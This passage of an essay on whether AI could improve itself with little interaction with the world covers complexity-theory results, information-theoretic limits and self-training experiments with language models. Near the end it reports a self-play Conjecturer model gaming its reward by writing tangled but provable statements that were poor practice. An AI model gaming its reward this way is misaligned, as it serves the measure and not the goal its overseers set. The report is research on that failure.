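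Asymptotic optimality, meaning optimality on large enough inputs, is therefore a weak property, because it only moves the difficulty of finding a good algorithm into the constants. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous" and presents the paper partly as a warning about how much constants matter.

A result from October 2026 is another example. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. In its best-known form, 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Many other hardness results depended on it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog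 Computational Complexity. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. A Claude model also refuted it in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien then worked out how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm helps. According to his paper *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Some people wondered whether a practical version might exist. Fortnow replied, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that it would never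 beat the solvers engineers already use.

M has another limitation that better constants would not remove. Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". Winning a chess game from a given position is well specified, but learning a new job from a few examples or writing a persuasive letter is not, because nobody can write down formally what counts as success. The meta-level problem of finding the learning algorithm that does best on the problems our world produces is also poorly specified. To state it for M, somebody would first have to describe those problems formally, which is the assumption about the world that Wolpert complains nobody has written down.

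So a general algorithm that needs no interaction has existed for decades. Premise 1 also requires the algorithm to be efficient, and neither Levin's nor Hutter's is.

### How much faster algorithms can get

An AI might search far more cleverly than M does. For some of the most-studied problems in computer science, theorems that AI systems found in late 2026 establish precisely how much such a search would find.

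Matrix multiplication also matters in practice because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. Gasarch lists the record exponents in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). The record fell from Strassen's 2.81 to 2.376 by 1990, then by only about another 0.005 over the next 36 years. The last of those gains, to 2.371177, came from an AI-based optimiser at Google DeepMind in August 2026. In October, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 2.25. Aaronson points out in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it uses a completely different approach from the earlier records. Outside researchers soon re-proved the result, and Shpilka gave an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

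OpenAI followed this in November with a proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, since a method must at least write down the n² numbers in the product. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never imagined anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The compression would eventually make the network smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

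The paper also has a bound for matrices of any fixed size, which is more informative than the exponent. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact figure. For n = 10,000, the school method uses 10^12 multiplications and the bound is 5 × 10^8. So no AI, however intelligent, will find an exact, general method that cuts the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000 at that size. The largest possible saving may be much smaller, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

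Since the 1960s, the standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has taken about N log N operations for N data points. OpenAI's new method takes about N times the square root of log N, and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best possible for methods built from simple linear steps. With a million data points, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would need four or five times fewer operations if the constant factors were equal.

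Two other results showed that experts had been wrong about a limit. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a clever method solves it in about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points on a map with n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Most experts believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing this two years earlier, and he published them unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were little more than the fact that many people had tried and failed.

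In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. If the constants stayed the same, lowering the 3SUM exponent by 0.0008 would divide the running time for n numbers by n^0.0008. This would reduce the time by less than 2% for a billion numbers, and halving it would take a list of 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376.

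These cases should lower confidence in a limit supported only by failed attempts to beat it. They also suggest that the classic problems offer less room for practical speed-ups than one might hope, though the exponents for 3SUM and shortest paths could still fall a long way. But none of the theorems limits how efficiently a machine can learn. Researchers can reduce the computation needed to train a neural network by having it do fewer multiplications, and no known theorem gives a useful minimum for how many it needs to reach a given level of skill.

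### Unique games and P versus NP

Many problems in planning and design are too hard to solve exactly, so people settle for approximations. The Max-Cut problem, for instance, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and that many other optimisation problems have similar limits. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version in the proof assistant Lean.

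P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nearly everyone believes that P and NP are different. If they are the same, Levin search already solves every problem in NP in polynomial time whenever a solution exists, though with an impractically large constant factor. If they are different, no algorithm can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, whether people designed it or an AI found it by improving itself.

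The question was still open in late November 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved a closely related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant put forward in the 1970s as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To get the permanent, one picks one number from each row and column, multiplies them together, and adds up the results for every set of picks. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted instead of added. This small change allows a shortcut, so the determinant takes only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The theorem shows that no polynomial number of these operations is enough to compute the permanent.

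In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains why this doesn't settle P versus NP. The theorem covers only calculations made up of additions and multiplications, while ordinary programs can do much more, such as look at individual bits. He thinks the original question remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more optimistic. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he wrote that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and had now raised it to 96%. A day later, after the matrix multiplication result, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". The two experts disagreed in the same week on much the same evidence, so it's hard to say how close a proof is.

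### The argument from complexity, and Gwern's reply

Some people have used this theory to argue that an intelligence explosion can't happen. The technologist Ramez Naam points out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows steeply with the size of the molecule. He thinks designing minds is probably similar.

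In his simplest model, Naam measures intelligence by the ability to do AI research and assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A level 1 AI can build a level 2 AI. The level 2 AI works twice as fast, but in the same time it can build only a level 2.8 AI, because doubling the work multiplies the level reached by the square root of 2. The next levels are 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4.

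The model assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI starts from its own design and only has to overcome the extra difficulty. The levels are then 1, 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.7 and so on, growing without limit but steadily rather than explosively. We can't use complexity theory to tell which version is right, or whether the difficulty grows with the square at all, because nobody has managed to define and classify "design a mind" as a problem.

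In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs the general argument as a series of premises. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as NP-hard. These tasks can be solved only when they are small, so even the best agent will handle only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Slightly larger tasks bring slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. Therefore, AI will have small consequences. Gwern thinks the argument is valid but considers every premise doubtful or false.

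Most of his reply concerns what "hard" means. A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and an agent may never meet them. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem, but people have found the exact shortest tour for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. SAT was the first problem proved NP-hard, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check software. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better once somebody paints lines on the floor.

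Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal when two agents compete. Better code and specialised chips can make the same algorithm run many times faster, and an agent with more computers can do more work. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would probably limit human brains as much as machines. To outdo people, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the ones we evolved.

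Recent mathematics supports Gwern here. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of a given length is a problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for NP problems could find proofs of famous conjectures, provided short enough proofs exist. AI has recently proved several famous conjectures without such an algorithm. It had no guarantee of success, and Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, as one would expect from a good heuristic on a problem that is hard in the worst case. Fortnow now finds it hard to name a practical task, apart from breaking codes, that still needs P = NP.

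Gwern's reply seems right, and P ≠ NP should worry very few people who believe premise 1. But the reply supports only the possibility of powerful AI, which is a weaker claim than that a single algorithm could be found by thought alone. Several of his ways around hardness depend on knowing something about the cases that come up in practice. One of his examples is Timsort, a widely used sorting method that is fast partly because its designer knew that real lists are often already partly in order. A system that could study only its own code might work out that such a method was possible, but it would need some knowledge of real lists to see that the method was useful.

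## What counts as interaction with an environment, and what computation alone can add

Universal search needs nothing from outside the computer, but it is far too slow to use. Whether a practical system could work with little environmental interaction, as premise 3 requires, depends partly on what counts as interaction. A program that plays chess against itself, one that reads the whole internet and one that runs a chemistry laboratory all get feedback of some kind, and people who argue about premise 3 often mean different kinds.

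### A scale of feedback

Under the definition in premise 3, feedback counts as interaction only if the system could not have produced it by running code on what it already has. The table applies this test to six sources of feedback.

| Source | Example | Could the system have got it by running code on what it holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code only | Noticing that one of its routines repeats a calculation | Yes |
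| A proof checker | Running a new proof through Lean | Yes, because the checker is itself a program |
| Stored data | Testing a forecasting rule on old weather records | Yes, but somebody had to measure the weather |
| A simulator with known rules | Playing chess against itself | Yes, if the rules are exact |
| Measured training runs on its own hardware | Training two small networks and comparing them | Their error rates, yes; the time and electricity they use, no |
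| The physical world | Mixing two chemicals | No |

Sources along this scale differ in whether they can answer a new question and in whether their answers contain facts about the outside world. These two properties vary separately, and only the physical world has both in full. A chess simulator can work out what follows from any move in any position, but only in chess. Weather records are full of facts about the world, but they have no reading for a day when nobody measured the temperature.

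Training runs are hard to classify. A network's error after training follows from the code, the data and the random numbers that set its starting weights, so in principle somebody could work it out with pencil and paper. By the definition, then, the error is a product of computation. But nobody knows a reliable shortcut, so the system has to do the training run to find the error, much as a chemist has to do an experiment. The speed of the code, by contrast, depends on the temperature of the chips and on small faults in them, so the system has to make a physical measurement to find it, though this takes little effort.

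AlphaZero learned chess from a simulator. It started with the exact rules, a learning algorithm and no human games. It played against itself, used its network to guide a search through possible moves, and trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. It became superhuman without interacting with an environment, because everything it learned follows from the rules. This is good evidence that a system can gain a great deal of skill by computing. But a chess simulator reproduces the game exactly, whereas nobody has an exact set of rules for repairing old boilers. AlphaZero's designers also supplied the learning algorithm, so it did not have to find one.

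An AI that holds the whole internet but takes no new measurements also passes the test. The internet contains the results of several centuries of experiments, so such an AI could learn general relativity by looking it up. Premise 3 therefore requires only that the AI need little *new* feedback, which is a weaker claim than that it could work everything out by pure thought. How much new feedback an AI needs is still the useful question, because any real AI would start with this stored information, and the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how often the AI had to stop and wait for feedback from the world.

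### The argument that computation adds nothing

According to one mathematical argument, a closed system, one that gets no new feedback, can't gain any information by computing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set out the two inequalities behind this argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, then dispute what people infer from them.

One is the data processing inequality. Let W be something in the world, X the data that somebody has collected about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X. Then

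I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose W is the toss of a fair coin and X is the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. An AI could translate the report, summarise it or reason about it for a thousand years, and the result would still carry at most 0.53 bits about how the coin landed.

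The other inequality concerns Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any program f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

A program can output f(x) by joining the shortest programs for x and f with a few instructions, whose length is the constant c. So the shortest description of f(x) is never longer than these parts combined. AlphaZero's weights fill megabytes, but a short program can generate them using only the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and a starting number for the random choices. By this measure, the trained weights contain hardly any more information than AlphaZero had before its first game.

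The limit looks even tighter for a program that repeatedly rewrites itself. Aaronson explains in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that a deterministic system's starting state and the number of steps it has run are enough to specify its current state, and writing down the number t takes only about log₂ t bits. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that, for the same reason, the complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A billion rounds of self-improvement would therefore add about 30 bits, or less than four letters of text. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

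*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that the argument would also make evolution and a child's learning impossible. This reply fails because evolution and children constantly take in information from outside. Yudkowsky gave a better reply in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), asking why a system should need more Kolmogorov complexity to be more effective. Random noise has maximal complexity and is useless. A trained AlphaZero beats an untrained one even though it is barely more complex.

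*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) concludes more narrowly from the same limits that nothing pushes a language model to improve if it only learns to reproduce its own outputs. To improve itself, a system needs a way to propose changes and a criterion for judging them other than how closely they match what it already does. This seems right, but the criterion need not come from the outside world. In chess, AlphaZero's criterion was who won, which the rules of the game determine.

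### Observers with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues accept that both inequalities are mathematically correct, but object that they describe an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could derive a complete list of the best chess moves from the rules at once, so the list would give it no new information. For an observer with limited computing power, having a description of AlphaZero is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

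One example from cryptography is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that look random. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 seeds, find the one that matches the bits seen so far, and predict the rest, so for this observer the million bits contain only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the output is almost as unpredictable as random bits of the same length. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

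A generator like this creates only randomness, and nobody can learn anything from its output. To measure what an observer *can* learn, Finzi and colleagues define a quantity they call epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". Take a source of data X and a time limit T, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within that limit. For each one, add the length of the program, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help, E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Then

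epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the length of the best program for explaining the data that the observer can run within its compute limit, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable with that program. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A long series of coin tosses has a great deal of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns heads and tails a probability of 50% each. Data have high epiplexity when the best program is long because it captures many regularities that a short, fast program would miss.

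Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They record the network's loss on each new piece of data, subtract the trained network's loss on the same data, and add up the differences. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the network has learned a lot of structure. A stricter method, in which a second network learns from the first, usually gives estimates several times smaller. The two methods still rank datasets by epiplexity in mostly the same order, so comparisons between datasets mean more than the absolute numbers.

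### Three rules for a row of cells

Their main test of whether computation can create learnable structure uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which have standard numbers.

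Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells and ran a rule for 48 steps. They trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the final row from the first. The dataset for each rule contained 100 million tokens, the small units of data that such networks process.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Result of training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
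| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Loss fell to its minimum almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour holds a 1 | Loss never fell | Almost none | As high as possible |
| 54 | Its old value, flipped if either neighbour holds a 1 | Loss kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 15 is easy because each step only moves the row one place to the right and flips every value. After 48 steps, the flips have cancelled out and the row has moved 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks found no pattern in it. Rule 54 also produces complicated rows, but they contain small shapes that travel and collide in regular ways. A network can learn how these shapes behave without following every cell.

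All three rules fit on one line and take equally long to run. By the classical measures, none of them adds information to the starting row, yet rule 54 gave the networks a lot to learn. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that a closed system can't produce anything worth learning from. It is also a warning to anyone who wants an AI to generate its own training data, as some language models already do, because two programs with the same length and running time can differ greatly in how much a learner gets from them.

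The networks in this experiment did not have the rule, but a self-improving AI would normally have its own code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's source code. Finzi and colleagues saw something similar in a second experiment with rule 54, in which they let some networks write out the intermediate rows before the final one. With little compute, these networks did worse than those that went straight to the final row. Above a certain amount of compute, they suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Knowledge of the travelling shapes helps only a system that lacks the compute to apply the rule repeatedly.

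Chess is different because AlphaZero started with the full rules and still had almost everything to learn. No computer can follow every line of play to the end, so being able to judge which positions are strong helps with any realistic amount of compute. An AI that studies its own learning algorithm probably faces a similar problem, because it can't tell from the code alone how good the trained model will be.

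The theorems about epiplexity are also weaker than the experiments. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which they admit is very modest. The evidence that computation can create much more comes from measurements like those for rule 54. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a network has learned will help with any particular task.

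In one case, rearranging stored data did make it more useful. Researchers took a large collection of online chess games and wrote each game out in two ways, either with the moves first and the final position last, or with the final position first. The moves determine the position, so a network can predict the position from them fairly easily. Working back from the position to the moves is harder, and the position-first version had higher epiplexity. After some further training, networks that had learned from that version were about as good at chess puzzles as networks that had learned from the moves-first version, and much better at judging which side was ahead.

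The idea that usable information depends on the observer is older than epiplexity. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in physics, traces it to predictive V-information, an earlier theory in which computation can also create usable information. Nottingham, in a short defence of the data processing inequality, objects that in such theories the extra information comes from the choice of what to compute. For example, a computer can try every key on an encrypted message, but it can't pick out the right result unless it already has some information about the message's language. This is a good objection for messages and any other task where success is hard to recognise, but it has much less force where there is a verifier. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, and a fairly small program can check a proof.

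### Facts that no computation can supply

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid the first h cells of the starting row, and trained networks to predict the result from the remaining cells. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells. With enough computation, the loss fell to h bits and stayed there. The networks had worked out everything that the visible cells implied, but the hidden cells had been chosen at random, so more computation could not reveal them.

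The world is full of facts like this, which could have been otherwise for all the system knows. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a computer scientist who writes as OMN, gives the example of a person with three siblings. No intelligence can deduce the sex of the third sibling just from knowing that the first is male and the second is female. It might manage with a page of family photographs, but those would be more data.

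The best-known dispute about this limit concerns a falling apple. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), a world of unusually clever people receives a grid of about four million bits from the stars every ten years. From a few of these grids, they work out much of the physics of the universe that sent them. Yudkowsky then claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher.

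His broader point is that a limit on inference may be very far away. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but even a small picture contains millions of bits. People who say there is a limit tend to assume it lies near what humans can manage.

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal takes the claim to mean that the reasoner would soon rate Newton's law of gravity as likely and give general relativity a decent chance. A few frames could reveal a lot, including that there are solid objects, that they move in three dimensions, and that the falling apple is speeding up. But they would not show that masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move toward each other, which if anything is evidence against Newton's law.

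The gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a ball weighing about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. With only the video, it is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

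The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and light that grazes the Sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal also tricked readers by using computer-generated pictures of the apple and the grass, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

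The claim is wrong as titotal reads it, but Yudkowsky's actual wording is more modest. The spaceship also helps his case a little, because Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from the inside. But for a reasoner of this kind, merely considering a theory means very little. Suppose the shortest program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory. Under Solomonoff's prior, general relativity then starts with 2^−1000 times the weight of Newton's theory, or about 10^−301. Both theories predict the same pixels for a falling apple, so the video doesn't change this ratio. Yudkowsky lists this among the theoretical limits, since a bit of data can't convey anything about a quantity it isn't correlated with. To rely on general relativity, the reasoner would need an observation that the two theories predict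 differently.

### Benthall on data and prediction

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses the need for data to argue against an intelligence explosion. The paper responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea that a machine might rapidly improve itself. Benthall argues that any such machine would have to get better at prediction, and asks how it could do that.

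The model is an agent that follows Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies this by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. According to Benthall, the agent has four ways to predict better:

- It can carry out the calculation more accurately, until it is perfectly accurate.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
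- It could use a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because a prior is by definition whatever the agent assumes before it learns from data.
- It can get better data. There is no upper limit to this, but the agent can't do it autonomously, because it has to interact with the thing it wants to know about.

Benthall concludes that a system gains little by rewriting its own software, and that it would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings. Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument".

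Benthall is right about data, as the falling apple illustrates, but the limits on accuracy and speed are much less of an obstacle. A perfectly accurate calculation over all computable hypotheses would be Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Every real system roughly approximates it, and nobody knows how much better the approximations could get. A self-improving AI might spend a very long time improving its approximation before it came near the limit.

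The claim about priors is true by definition, but it matters less than it seems to. An AI can find that its assumptions fit old data badly and build a successor with better assumptions. Benthall would have to call this learning from data, not a change of prior, but the successor makes better predictions even though the AI has taken no new measurements.

### Which side a learning algorithm falls on

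Whether one learning algorithm is better than another depends partly on mathematics and partly on facts about the world. Whether one procedure gives the same result as another in fewer steps is a purely mathematical question. For example, nobody had to observe the world to find or check the new method for multiplying matrices. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, considers advances in algorithms "doable using mostly theoretical and mathematical research".

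Sotala also stresses that nobody becomes an expert without good feedback. The paper cites a list in which chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. People in the first group tend to find out quickly whether they were right. A computer can provide this feedback by itself in chess and mathematics, but checking a weather forecast requires waiting for the weather or using records of past days.

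But a learning algorithm also contains a prior, such as a convolutional network's assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. An AI that had never seen any data could decide to prefer simple explanations, but it would have no reason to expect that pattern. OMN describes such assumptions as knowledge, which "has to come from somewhere", and argues that a system is far too unlikely to find the right ones by luck. So an AI with no data could make a given learning algorithm faster, but it could not find out which algorithm suits our world.

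An AI with a large store of data is much better off. A general learning algorithm depends on very broad facts, for example that objects persist, that nearby things affect each other more than distant ones, and that a pattern seen many times will probably appear again. Evidence for these facts is spread throughout any large collection of text, pictures and measurements, unlike evidence for a new drug's side effects or for a law of physics that shows up only during an eclipse. The algorithm is also small. If Byrnes is right that the brain's learning rule fits into part of a genome, the AI is looking for at most some millions of bits of design, and the internet holds vastly more data than that. The hard part for such an AI would be the computation needed to extract the design from the data, which neither of the two inequalities limits.

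The store mostly records what people did and saw, so it contains little about what would happen if the AI itself tried something new, such as running a laboratory with robots. A learning algorithm that works well on records may work badly when it has to choose its own experiments, and stored data can only partly reveal this. The AI would also have to time its programs on real chips. Both kinds of test are compatible with premise 3, which allows a little interaction, as long as a few tests are enough.

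But a system can need very little from the outside world and still improve slowly, because it usually has to judge each new learning algorithm by a training run. If each comparison takes a month on ten thousand chips, the AI will spend most of its time waiting for its own training runs to finish.

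## Systems that train on tasks and data they make themselves

A system can keep its learning algorithm and generate its own training tasks or data, instead of testing other algorithms. AlphaZero did this by playing against itself. Since 2025, several groups have tried it with language models, which can generate programming or mathematics problems and train on their own answers.

### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

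*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model both writes and solves programming exercises. Each cycle has five steps.

1. The model sees a few of its earlier exercises and writes a different one, which consists of a short program and an input. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, and the input is 5.
2. The computer runs the program in Python. It rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it records the output, 13, as the right answer.
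3. The same model tries to fill in a missing piece of the exercise. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 13, or write a program that fits some example inputs and outputs. Python checks every answer.
4. A right answer earns a reward of 1. Setting the exercise earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or nothing if they all succeed or all fail. An exercise that the model solves once in eight tries therefore earns 7/8.
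5. A reinforcement-learning rule adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded outputs more likely.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

The main test used a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code. Training raised the average of its programming and mathematics scores from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points, although this training used only code. Models trained on programming problems chosen by people gained less than one point in mathematics on average.

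The best earlier system of this size started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 and scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 mathematics problems that people had collected. The Absolute Zero Reasoner reached only 46.8% when it started from the same version. Training on self-made tasks was therefore competitive with training on human-collected ones, but not clearly better.

The system had no environmental interaction by the definition in premise 3, because Python is a program it could run itself. But it started from a model trained on a vast amount of human text and code, and the gains depended heavily on which model it started from. They were 5.7 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, 13.2 for one with 14 billion, and only 3.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Some of the training may just have brought out abilities the models already had.

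Another test bears on premise 4, because setting exercises is the one part of the cycle where greater skill could speed up later learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve exercises, and not to set better ones, it reached 45.4%, which is 1.4 points lower than when they trained it to do both. Most of the gain therefore came from practice rather than from getting better at choosing what to practise.

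### What happens after more rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-weight model. With every method, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They give the most detail for R-Zero, which has no verifier and instead treats the solver's most common answer to a question as the right one.

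| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The last two columns show that the model was losing whole ways of solving problems, as well as becoming less reliable.

Wang and colleagues traced this to exercises that had stopped containing anything new. After each round, they trained a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. If P is the distribution of texts in one round, P′ is the distribution in the next, and the small model fits P exactly, this difference is

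gain = KL(P′ ‖ P) + H(P′) − H(P)

H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of a round's texts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse a model of the old texts predicts the new texts than a model of the new texts would. If a round repeats the previous one, the gain is zero. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping the runs when the gain stayed that low raised their average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. With the paper's own method, adding outside problems that resembled the model's mistakes raised accuracy in mathematics by a further 2.1 points.

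Other groups have seen early plateaus. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), scores stopped rising after the third of six rounds, and in *π-Play* (2026) they rose little after the second. These were all small models, and size seems to matter. According to *Tool-R0* (2026), less capable models level off within a few rounds, while more capable ones improve more slowly but for longer.

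In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) achieved the longest-lasting gains. They gave a 7-billion-weight model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. One copy of the model, the Solver, tried to prove them, and Lean checked its proofs. For each statement the Solver had not yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier related one for the Solver to try as well. A third copy, the Guide, scored each new statement for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward was this score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

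Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write tangled statements. More than 80% of them ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original statements. They received high rewards because they were hard but provable, even though they were poor practice for the problems that mattered.

With the Guide, the system was still improving after 200 rounds. By then it had proved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion weights could prove in four attempts at each. But the system's smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on its successes, so a fairer comparison is with the same small model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The new system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that this version never proved.

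So self-made exercises can take a model beyond what practice on the original problems achieves, but the gains still diminish. A curve fitted to the results levels off at about 67% of the statements. People also had to supply the statements and write the Guide's instructions, which they refined by reading bad exercises from a long trial run. When the Conjecturer had neither the target statements nor the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. *GASP* (2026) similarly reports that, in programming, known hard problems make self-made exercises more useful than Absolute Zero's.

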